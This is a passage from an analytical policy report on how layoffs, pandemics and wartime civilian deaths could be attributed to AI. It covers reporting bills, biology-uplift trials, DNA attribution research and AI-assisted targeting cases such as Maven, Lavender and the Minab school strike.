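Lawmakers have responded by proposing to ask employers clearer or broader questions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they laid off for reasons "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating their work. The Labor Department could extend the requirement to large private companies. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a Senate version in 2025. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced the House version on 19 June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026). Neither version had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January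 2027.

Besides layoffs, the bill would require companies to report hires due to AI, workers in retraining, and positions occupied in the previous quarter that they had decided not to refill. Counting unfilled positions would capture some of the jobs lost to slower hiring, but not new posts that companies would have created without AI.

The bill defines "artificial intelligence" but not "substantially due to", and it has no penalty for leaving the report blank. Because it refers to replacing workers' functions, it may also exclude layoffs made in anticipation of AI and layoffs at companies that lost customers to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the homework-help company Chegg as an example of a company that lost customers this way. Students began asking chatbots for help, so Chegg needed fewer staff whether or not it used AI itself.

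The figures would also arrive late for use as a policy trigger. Companies would have 30 days after each quarter to report, and the Labor Department would have to publish within 60 days of the quarter's end. A layoff on 1 October might not appear in the figures until 1 March. By then a worker with the standard 26 weeks of unemployment benefit would have about a month left.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, would instead amend the federal WARN Act. According to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, describe the AI, and estimate in good faith what percentage of the job losses was due to it. The Labor Department would have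 300 days to issue guidance on the "substantial factor" test. Fisher Phillips thought the draft unlikely to advance before Congress's August recess and expected any momentum to come in 2027. House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the draft early, but a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours.

The draft would protect employers from challenges to their percentages if their estimates are reasonable. Without this protection, lawyers would probably advise their clients to report as little as possible, because any figure could end up in court. But it also lets an employer choose the low end of a reasonable range at no risk. If AI's true share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, many employers will report 10%. Adding up thousands of such reports will not cancel the errors, because the errors all go in the same direction.

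The choice of words matters as much as honesty. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people. It would have dismissed 100 of them because of AI alone and 600 because of falling sales alone. The other 300 lost their jobs only because both happened. A truthful employer could report any of these figures.

| Question put to the employer | Layoffs attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| How many were due to AI in whole or in part? | 400 |
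| How many were "substantially due to" AI? | 100 to 400 |
| Was AI a "substantial factor", and if so, for what percentage? | 0, or 100 to 400 |
| Did automation contribute? (officials then count everyone in the notice) | 1,000 |

The zero in the third row is possible because the company might decide that AI was not a substantial factor in the layoff as a whole, and then it would not have to give an estimate. A trigger based on such reports would be subject to these same differences, and a later change in official guidance could set it off even if the number of layoffs stayed the same.

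Some states have acted before Congress. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to address in their WARN notices whether job losses are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September, which takes effect in July 2027. California will publish quarterly summaries, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change the size thresholds or penalties. The summaries will therefore leave out small layoffs.

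New York legislators have proposed several fixes for the state's form. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), introduced in January, would have employers state whether job losses resulted from AI or automation "in whole or in part" and give an estimated percentage. The AI Labor Information Act, which has passed the legislature, would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on displaced workers, reduced hours and unfilled posts. Governor Hochul had not signed it by 27 August, when its sponsors urged her to do so in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

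A third New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require employers that eliminated jobs "in whole or in substantial part" because of AI to give the affected workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages, or a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. The bill would help workers, but it would also give employers much more reason to say that AI was not a substantial part of the decision. Data on AI-related layoffs would probably become less accurate unless inspectors could examine company records.

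### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has spent decades certifying job losses by cause. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 to compensate people who lost work as the country lowered its tariffs. Workers who could show that imports or offshoring had affected their jobs received longer unemployment benefits, paid training, and help with relocation and health insurance. Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, proposes the program as a starting point for "AI Adjustment Assistance".

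The programme's original causal test was so strict that the government approved no group of workers until 1969. The 1962 Act required that increased imports be the major factor in the job losses, and that the increase result in major part from tariff concessions. The Trade Act of 1974 removed the link to concessions and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the losses, which it defined as being an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other. The 300 job losses that needed two causes in the example above would have a good chance of qualifying under the 1974 test and very little chance under the 1962 test.

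To apply, workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department. Investigators checked whether the firm's sales or production had fallen and whether its customers had switched to imports. The law later required a decision within 40 days, and workers the department turned down could sue in the US Court of International Trade. The department certified a whole group of workers at a firm, so it never had to answer the hardest question about individual cases, such as whether a particular machinist would have kept her job without imports. As a result, it also certified some people who would have lost their jobs anyway.

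AI's role in a layoff would be harder to investigate than the role of imports. Customs officials record what enters the country, and an investigator can ask a firm's customers where they now buy steel or shirts. Nobody outside a company keeps a similar record of which tasks its software has taken over. An investigator would need the company's software logs and planning documents, and even these might not show why it left a vacancy unfilled.

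An employer had little reason to hide the effect of imports, since the federal government paid for the benefits and the employer could file the petition itself. An AI programme could copy this by ensuring that whoever supplies the evidence doesn't pay for the benefits. Employers might then exaggerate AI's role to get their former staff better benefits at no cost to themselves, so officials would still have to check. But workers and employers would both be willing to hand over documents.

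Because benefits depended on the cause of the job loss, they became subject to the politics of that cause. Ronald Reagan cut the programme as part of his welfare reforms, and Barack Obama secured its last expansion in a deal over his authority to negotiate trade agreements. Critics complained throughout that too few workers qualified and that help came only after they had lost their jobs. Senator Gary Peters proposed extending the programme to cover automation, but Congress let the programme expire in June 2022. Only workers whose petitions the department had already approved still receive benefits.

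Dunn's proposal would avoid most of the investigation. States could automatically enrol everyone who receives a WARN notice, whatever the reason for the layoff, and charge AI companies licence fees to help pay for it. Workers would not have to wait for a finding on whether AI caused their layoff or rely on their employer to be honest about it. The 12 nurses in the Bronx would still get nothing, because their hospital did not have to send a notice. Graduates whom no company had hired would get nothing either.

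## How could a pandemic be traced to AI?

Before blaming AI for a pandemic, investigators would have to determine whether there is an unusual outbreak, whether its origin was natural, accidental or deliberate, who was responsible, and whether AI made a difference. They may spend years finding out whether the outbreak resulted from anyone's decision at all, whereas with a layoff it is clear who made the decision.

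The order matters because each answer narrows the search for the next. AI companies have millions of users, and investigators can't pick out the relevant conversations until they have a suspect. They could ask a company to find every conversation about the disease, but most of the results would come from students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

| Question | Main evidence | Who holds it | How long an answer has taken |
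|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an unusual outbreak? | Doctors' reports, patient counts, laboratory tests | Hospitals, health ministries | COVID-19: a month from the first report to WHO's declaration of an emergency |
| Was it natural, accidental or deliberate? | Early cases, animal samples, laboratory records | Mostly the country where it began | COVID-19: still unsettled after almost seven years |
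| Who was responsible? | Genetic sequences, purchases, messages, witnesses | Police, intelligence agencies, laboratories, suppliers | US anthrax letters of 2001: almost seven years to name a culprit |
| Did AI make a difference? | Chat logs, the suspect's notes and skills | AI companies, the suspect | No precedent |

### Noticing the outbreak

Health agencies learn of most outbreaks because a doctor or someone else reports unusual illness. They also compare patient numbers with a baseline from the same weeks of earlier years. Suppose a region's hospitals usually admit about 40 people a week with severe pneumonia in early December, give or take 13. If the agency sets its alert at 53, ordinary variation will trigger it in about one week in 40, so an agency that monitors 100 such regions will get two or three false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 60 would cut these to about one every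 ten weeks, but an outbreak that added 15 patients a week in one region would usually not trigger the alert.

A single case of some diseases, such as smallpox, would be an emergency anywhere because the baseline is zero. COVID-19 was first noticed as a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause in Wuhan, China.

A baseline also makes it possible to estimate the total harm without diagnosing each victim. Countries reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) up to May 2023. WHO put the true toll at 20 million or more by comparing deaths from all causes with the number expected without the pandemic.

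Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The government must notify if at least two of four conditions hold: the event is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. It must also share information about unexpected events "irrespective of origin or source", so the duty is the same for a suspected attack as for a natural outbreak.

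The International Health Regulations have been in force since 2007 and bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Amendments that took effect in September 2025 let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", its new highest alert level. The conditions include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to health systems' capacity, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body, explains that amendments bind every member state that does not opt out in time, whereas a country must ratify the separate Pandemic Agreement to be bound by it.

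WHO can declare a public health emergency without determining where the disease came from. It declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, a month after it learned of the cluster of cases in Wuhan. The World Bank's pandemic bonds likewise paid out based on measures such as deaths and spread. A harm trigger that released money for vaccines and hospitals could work the same way, without anyone having to determine whether AI contributed to the pandemic.

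### Finding the origin

In 2021, WHO set up an advisory group of 27 scientists to assess where COVID-19 came from. The group's report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), considers four explanations: infection from animals, an accident in a laboratory or during field research, imported frozen food, and deliberate alteration of the virus followed by an escape. The group found that most of the published scientific evidence supports an animal origin. It found nothing new to support the frozen-food explanation, and no evidence that favoured deliberate alteration over natural evolution. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident.

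Both leading explanations for the origin of COVID-19 lack important evidence. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats, are too distant to be its direct source, and nobody has traced the wild animals sold at Wuhan's Huanan market back through the farms and traders that supplied them. WHO asked China for staff health records, biosafety audits and interviews to assess the laboratory explanation, but China refused. WHO (2025) adds that China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. China regards the work within its borders as finished and has proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries.

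These refusals are only weak evidence of guilt, because a government may also refuse in order to protect its spies or avoid embarrassment. Other governments held back too. WHO asked for the data behind US intelligence reports and did not get it, and Germany replied that its own report was not finished.

US intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 even with access to secret material. In an October 2021 assessment, four intelligence bodies favoured natural infection with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. They agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. Policymakers could therefore have decided within two years that a rule covering only deliberate attacks did not apply, but they would still not know whether a rule that also covered accidents did.

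The dispute has since become more political. The White House's *Lab Leak* page presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, contrary to the advisory group's view of the evidence. In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported the US intelligence director's accusation against a former senior health official. As late as November, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) described a dispute over whether the government could release more of its files. Politics may have affected the advisory group too. Three members, from institutes in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication.

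A pandemic's origin becomes harder to trace over time because antibodies fade and traders sell their animals. Koopmans, Daszak and colleagues were the independent international members of the joint WHO–China team that studied the virus's origins in early 2021. In *Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), they warned that the inquiry had stalled and that time was running out for key studies. Some of the evidence that was missing then no longer exists. Even after the advisory group's final report, 23 of its original members wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that there could be no certainty without more data.

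COVID-19 may be an unusually slow case, because one government controlled most of the evidence. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained threats, so people soon knew the attack was deliberate. But when a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars in 1984 and sickened 751 people, officials first blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. The truth came out about a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his followers. Soviet officials blamed bad meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and Russia's president admitted a military cause only in 1992.

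If investigators concluded that an outbreak began with an accident, they would still have to ask whether AI contributed, because a laboratory worker might have followed bad advice from a chatbot.

### Tracing a design to its designer

An engineered organism's genetic sequence may give a clue to who engineered it. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and equipment. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the pattern of these choices a "methodological signature". Software can learn such patterns from sequences whose designers are known and then rank the likely designers of a new sequence.

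Researchers have mostly tested methods for tracing engineered DNA to its source on plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists routinely use. Laboratories deposit them in a public repository called Addgene, which records who made each one. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a neural network on about 42,000 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. It picked the right laboratory 48% of the time and placed it among the top ten 70% of the time. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) reached 70% accuracy among more than 1,300 laboratories, where a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) describe a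 method that picked the right laboratory 76% of the time and placed it among the top ten 85% of the time. PlasmidHawk can also identify the stretches of sequence behind each prediction, which would make the prediction easier for a defence lawyer to challenge and for a court to trust.

These scores come from laboratories that had already deposited their work under their own names. An attacker may never have deposited anything. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that the designer's laboratory is in the database, and the software ranks the right laboratory first 70% of the time when it is. The top-ranked laboratory then has a 35% chance of being the right one. The real figure could be lower, because plasmids are much easier to trace than a whole pathogen from a secret programme. The method also can't help if nobody engineered the pathogen.

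Even a correct match identifies only a laboratory, where dozens of people may have worked. Alley and colleagues therefore tried to calibrate their software, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. Investigators can then weigh a prediction against purchase records, travel and witness statements. This seems the right use for the software, because a list of ten laboratories could save the police months of work but would be poor grounds for an arrest.

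### Why missing logs prove little

Once investigators have a suspect, they can ask AI companies for that person's chat logs. A log can show what the suspect asked, whether the model refused, and when it gave any useful advice. Few other records could show so directly that AI played a part. But the companies hold these logs, and a company whose model might have helped start a pandemic has a strong interest in how much investigators find.

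If a company finds nothing in its logs, the suspect may have used another company's model or another person's account, or the company may have deleted the record. An open-weight model run on the suspect's own computer leaves no log with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in capability.

Even researchers who control an experiment can't fully track AI use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recorded every request to the models on their platform but could not rule out that participants had used models elsewhere. Another trial blocked AI tools on the devices of its internet-only group, but 4 of the 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally.

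Suppose investigators start with a 50% belief that AI helped a suspect, and think that if it did, they have a 40% chance of finding a log of that help. If they search and find nothing, their belief should fall only to 37.5%. Out of 100 such suspects, AI would have helped 50, and searches would find no log for 30 of them. Searches would also find no log for the 50 suspects AI didn't help, so AI would have helped 30 of the 80 suspects with no log.

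If investigators do find a log, it can make AI's role look larger than it was. The suspect may have asked for something that any textbook contains, or may have ignored the answer. The log proves that the suspect used AI, but not that the suspect would have failed without it, which is the fourth question.

### What the trials found

Researchers have used harmless tasks to test whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory into two groups. Three of the five with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants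 who got stuck.

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Pooling the results after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped modestly or not at all, and a very large average effect is unlikely.

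AI makes a bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, although the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

UK AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. Using 4.7 instead of 2.7 to calculate the share attributable to AI would make that share too large.

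In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts from the 153-person laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This finding weakens the common explanation that novices failed only because they lacked practical skill. The trial's results are already out of date because models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and a repeat today might well find a larger effect.

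Some newer trials compare a developer's new model with an existing one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 as planning aids for novices. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. A larger trial of this kind could show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but not how much AI as a whole has added to it.

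### From an average to one attacker

Suppose the police arrest a novice who used AI and succeeded. A prosecutor could estimate the share attributable to AI with the formula 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The laboratory trial's relative risk of 1.4 gives a share of about 30%, with an interval from below zero to 62%. If the prosecutor argued that the suspect mainly lacked knowledge, and used the 4.16 from the computer-based trial instead, the share would be 76%. The choice between two sound trials would therefore determine whether the estimate exceeds 50%, the threshold for "more probable than not".

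Neither figure is the probability that this suspect needed AI to succeed. In the laboratory trial, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. We would expect those totals if AI made almost no difference to anyone. But they could also occur if all four needed AI and its bad advice caused about five others to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The transcripts make some harm of this kind plausible. As with coding tools that both cause and prevent breaches, the formula gives only a lower limit on that probability.

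The suspect is also unlikely to resemble the average study participant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A successful attacker may also have had more time, money or help than the participants did.

Investigators would learn more from the suspect's own history. If the suspect had failed at one step for six months, asked a chatbot about it and succeeded the next day, that would be good evidence that the advice mattered, especially if it was hard to find elsewhere. Even a complete record does not always show whether the advice mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues had participants' transcripts and laboratory notebooks, but could not tell whether those who went wrong at one stage would have failed at the next anyway.

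### How confidence falls along the chain

Suppose investigators are fairly sure of each answer. In this invented example, the middle column gives the probability that each answer is right if all the earlier ones are, and the last column shows these probabilities multiplied together.

| Answer | Probability if the earlier answers are right | Probability that all answers so far are right |
|---|---|---|
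| There is a new outbreak | 95% | 95% |
| Its origin was deliberate | 80% | 76% |
| The suspect is responsible | 70% | 53% |
| The suspect would have failed without AI | 60% | 32% |

The answer to each of the four questions is more likely than not to be yes, but the whole claim is probably false because it requires all four. For the claim to be 50% likely, the four probabilities would need to average about 84%, and for it to be 90% likely, they would need to average more than 97%. A committee that voted on the questions one at a time could easily miss this, because it would answer yes to all four.

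One discovery can strengthen several answers at once. If the police found the suspect's laboratory and a detailed diary, the first three probabilities might rise to 99%, 98% and 97%. If the diary did not show whether the suspect could have managed without AI, the last probability would stay at 60%, and the probability of the whole claim would be 56%.

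## How could deaths in war be traced to AI in weapons?

After an airstrike, it is often clear within days whose missile it was, and the military that fired it knows how it chose the target. Investigators of a pandemic rarely start with this much information. But militaries keep their targeting records secret, and those records may not show whether anyone used AI.

A US strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 85 targets that night, and its chief technology officer said publicly that AI had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, and The Independent then asked whether AI had contributed. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*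 (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, and then that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. The hundreds of US civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed do not cover the technology used to select targets.

### Where AI enters the chain

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes as running from detecting an enemy object to assessing the result. AI can be used at several of these steps, and "AI caused this death" means something different at each.

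| What AI does | When it is a but-for cause of a civilian's death |
|---|---|
| Proposes a target | Analysts without AI would not have proposed it |
| Ranks targets | Without the ranking, the target would have been too low on the list to attack |
| Guides a munition to a target that a person chose | A munition without AI would have missed the civilian, or its pilot would have turned it away |
| Selects and attacks a target unaided | No person or other weapon would have attacked it |

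If an officer approves a strike on a house that nobody would have noticed without the software, AI is a but-for cause of the deaths, even though a human made the final decision. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't settle whether AI caused the deaths.

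A case from Syria in 2019 comes close to this. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes a US raid during which Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

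Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described to Democracy Now! how approval is also a weaker check when several programs pass results to one another. If one program mistakes a truck for a rocket launcher and the next gives it high priority, the officer approving the target sees a high-priority rocket launcher.

AI's effect on deaths in war is the difference between how many people a force kills with AI and how many the same force would have killed without it, under the same commanders and rules. Accuracy figures alone don't measure this difference. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the AI system Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. But analysts can check what Maven finds, and Maven can go through far more video than they can.

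Speed matters at least as much. Suppose an air force without AI strikes 100 targets a week, and 4 of them turn out to be civilian. With AI it strikes 400 a week, and 12 are civilian. The error rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, but the force makes eight more mistaken strikes each week, so 8 of the 12, or 67%, are attributable to AI. If the force would have hit the same 400 targets anyway over four weeks, it would have made 16 mistakes, and AI has prevented four. Investigators therefore need to know whether AI added targets or only let the force reach them sooner.

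Comparing civilian deaths before and after a military adopts AI won't show whether AI caused any change. Shabibi finds that civilian harm from US operations in Somalia increased as Maven arrived there in December 2017. However, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, which could have increased the harm without any AI. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest.

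### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can be flown by hand or steer itself using machine vision. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described how government forces in Libya had used new weapons against retreating fighters a year earlier. In a passage reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that the fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

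Press coverage began in late May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to pick its own targets had attacked soldiers, but then added "if confirmed". The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more careful.

The panel established less than many readers thought. The word "or" in its report leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and the sentence about programming does not show that any drone attacked without a link to its operator. As GPB noted, the report does not explicitly state that autonomous weapons killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" appears to refer to anti-aircraft systems, not people. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that the battle also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.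 The drone's manufacturer, STM, told Nikkei Asia that June that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

Witnesses could not have told whether a drone had chosen its own target. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), an autonomous drone looks just like any other, and even taking one apart may not show what it can do. The drone's settings that day, or its operators' testimony, might have shown how the target was chosen, but the panel published neither. Even proof that a drone had chosen its own target would not show that AI had raised the death toll, because the same fighters were already under fire from other weapons.

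### Target recommendation in Gaza

In April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza, +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) reported on an Israeli system of that name, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked 37,000 people. The officers said they knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean 3,700 people if that rate held across the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and called himself a "stamp of approval".

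Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and reported that the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. NZ Herald describes a process in which an analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

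The two accounts are partly compatible, because a program can be designed as a database while hurried officers treat its output as a list of targets. Files from a random sample of strikes would show where each name came from, what other evidence the analyst saw and how long the review took. The military has not published such files, and Airwars says Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in strikes that used AI. Without the files, readers can compare the officers' claims with the military's reply, but they cannot link a particular death to Lavender.

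The files would still not show whether the same deaths would have happened without AI. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews resulted from automation bias (people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion), pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Pressure and fatigue can lead to bad decisions even without AI.

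The number of civilian deaths also depends on commanders' rules. +972's sources said the army had at times allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. An invented example shows how such a rule interacts with a longer list of targets.

| | Strict rule: 1 civilian death per strike | Loose rule: 5 civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI: 100 strikes | 100 deaths | 500 deaths |
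| With AI: 1,000 strikes | 1,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths |

With AI and the loose rule, 5,000 civilians die. Removing AI would prevent 4,500 of these deaths, or 90%, and restoring the strict rule would prevent 4,000, or 80%. A government could truthfully blame either AI or the loose rule for most of the deaths.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same totals. Earlier counts had ranged from 156 to at least 175.

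Word got out 11 days after the strike on a school in Iran that the United States was responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials who described the military's preliminary findings. The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. As of 23 October, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not published its findings, even though members of Congress had been demanding them since July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

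Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from leaks. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's review. They said military records still labelled the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and recommends targets, then included the site among the first day's targets. Some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

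CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. They said officers had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts.

Even if all these leaks are accurate, they don't show whether the children would have lived without AI.

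| What is different | Would missiles still have hit the school? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The site's label is correct | Almost certainly not | The history of the database entry |
| Officers act on the warnings | Probably not | Records of who saw the warnings |
| No Maven, but just as many targets on the first day | Probably, because analysts would have used the same label | A test with analysts who don't have Maven |
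| No Maven, and fewer targets | Only if the site was a high priority | The ranked target list |

Only the last two rows bear on AI, and they may support opposite conclusions. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, so it is plausible that the list would have been shorter without Maven. But the United States had long prepared for a war with Iran and might have had a long list ready anyway.

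CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A program that compared old labels with recent satellite images might have detected the playground. If so, the people planning the strike made too little use of AI to check intelligence, and perhaps trusted another kind of AI too much.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and it did not have to determine what Maven had contributed. A harm trigger based on civilian deaths could likewise have fired within weeks, while one that required AI to be the cause would still not have fired in October.

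### What the Patriot inquiries found

Militaries have sometimes released their records. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and ten days later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, but its operators had to decide very quickly whether to believe a computer, a problem that can also arise with AI.

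In May 2004, 14 months after the Tornado was lost, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide and had not been trained to recognise false alarms.

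In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach might suit a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Iraqi forces launched nine ballistic missiles at the forces the Patriots were defending, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

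With access to the records, investigators could identify where each error arose and how to prevent another shootdown. They did not estimate what percentage of the harm was due to the software, and it is hard to see how they could have, since a working identification signal, narrower criteria or a better-connected battery might each have saved the Tornado's crew. Such an inquiry could support a policy trigger that requires only that software contributed, but not one that requires an attributable share.

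The victims were also allies or Americans. Britain had the Tornado's maintenance records and a close relationship with the military that shot it down. Iran has the ruins of the school but not the logs, which its enemy holds.

### How chemical-weapons investigators came to name perpetrators

International investigators have overcome some of this secrecy before. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent.

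In October 2017, the mechanism also held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun less than seven months earlier. An important part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched samples of ingredients from the declared stockpile Syria had given up a few years before.

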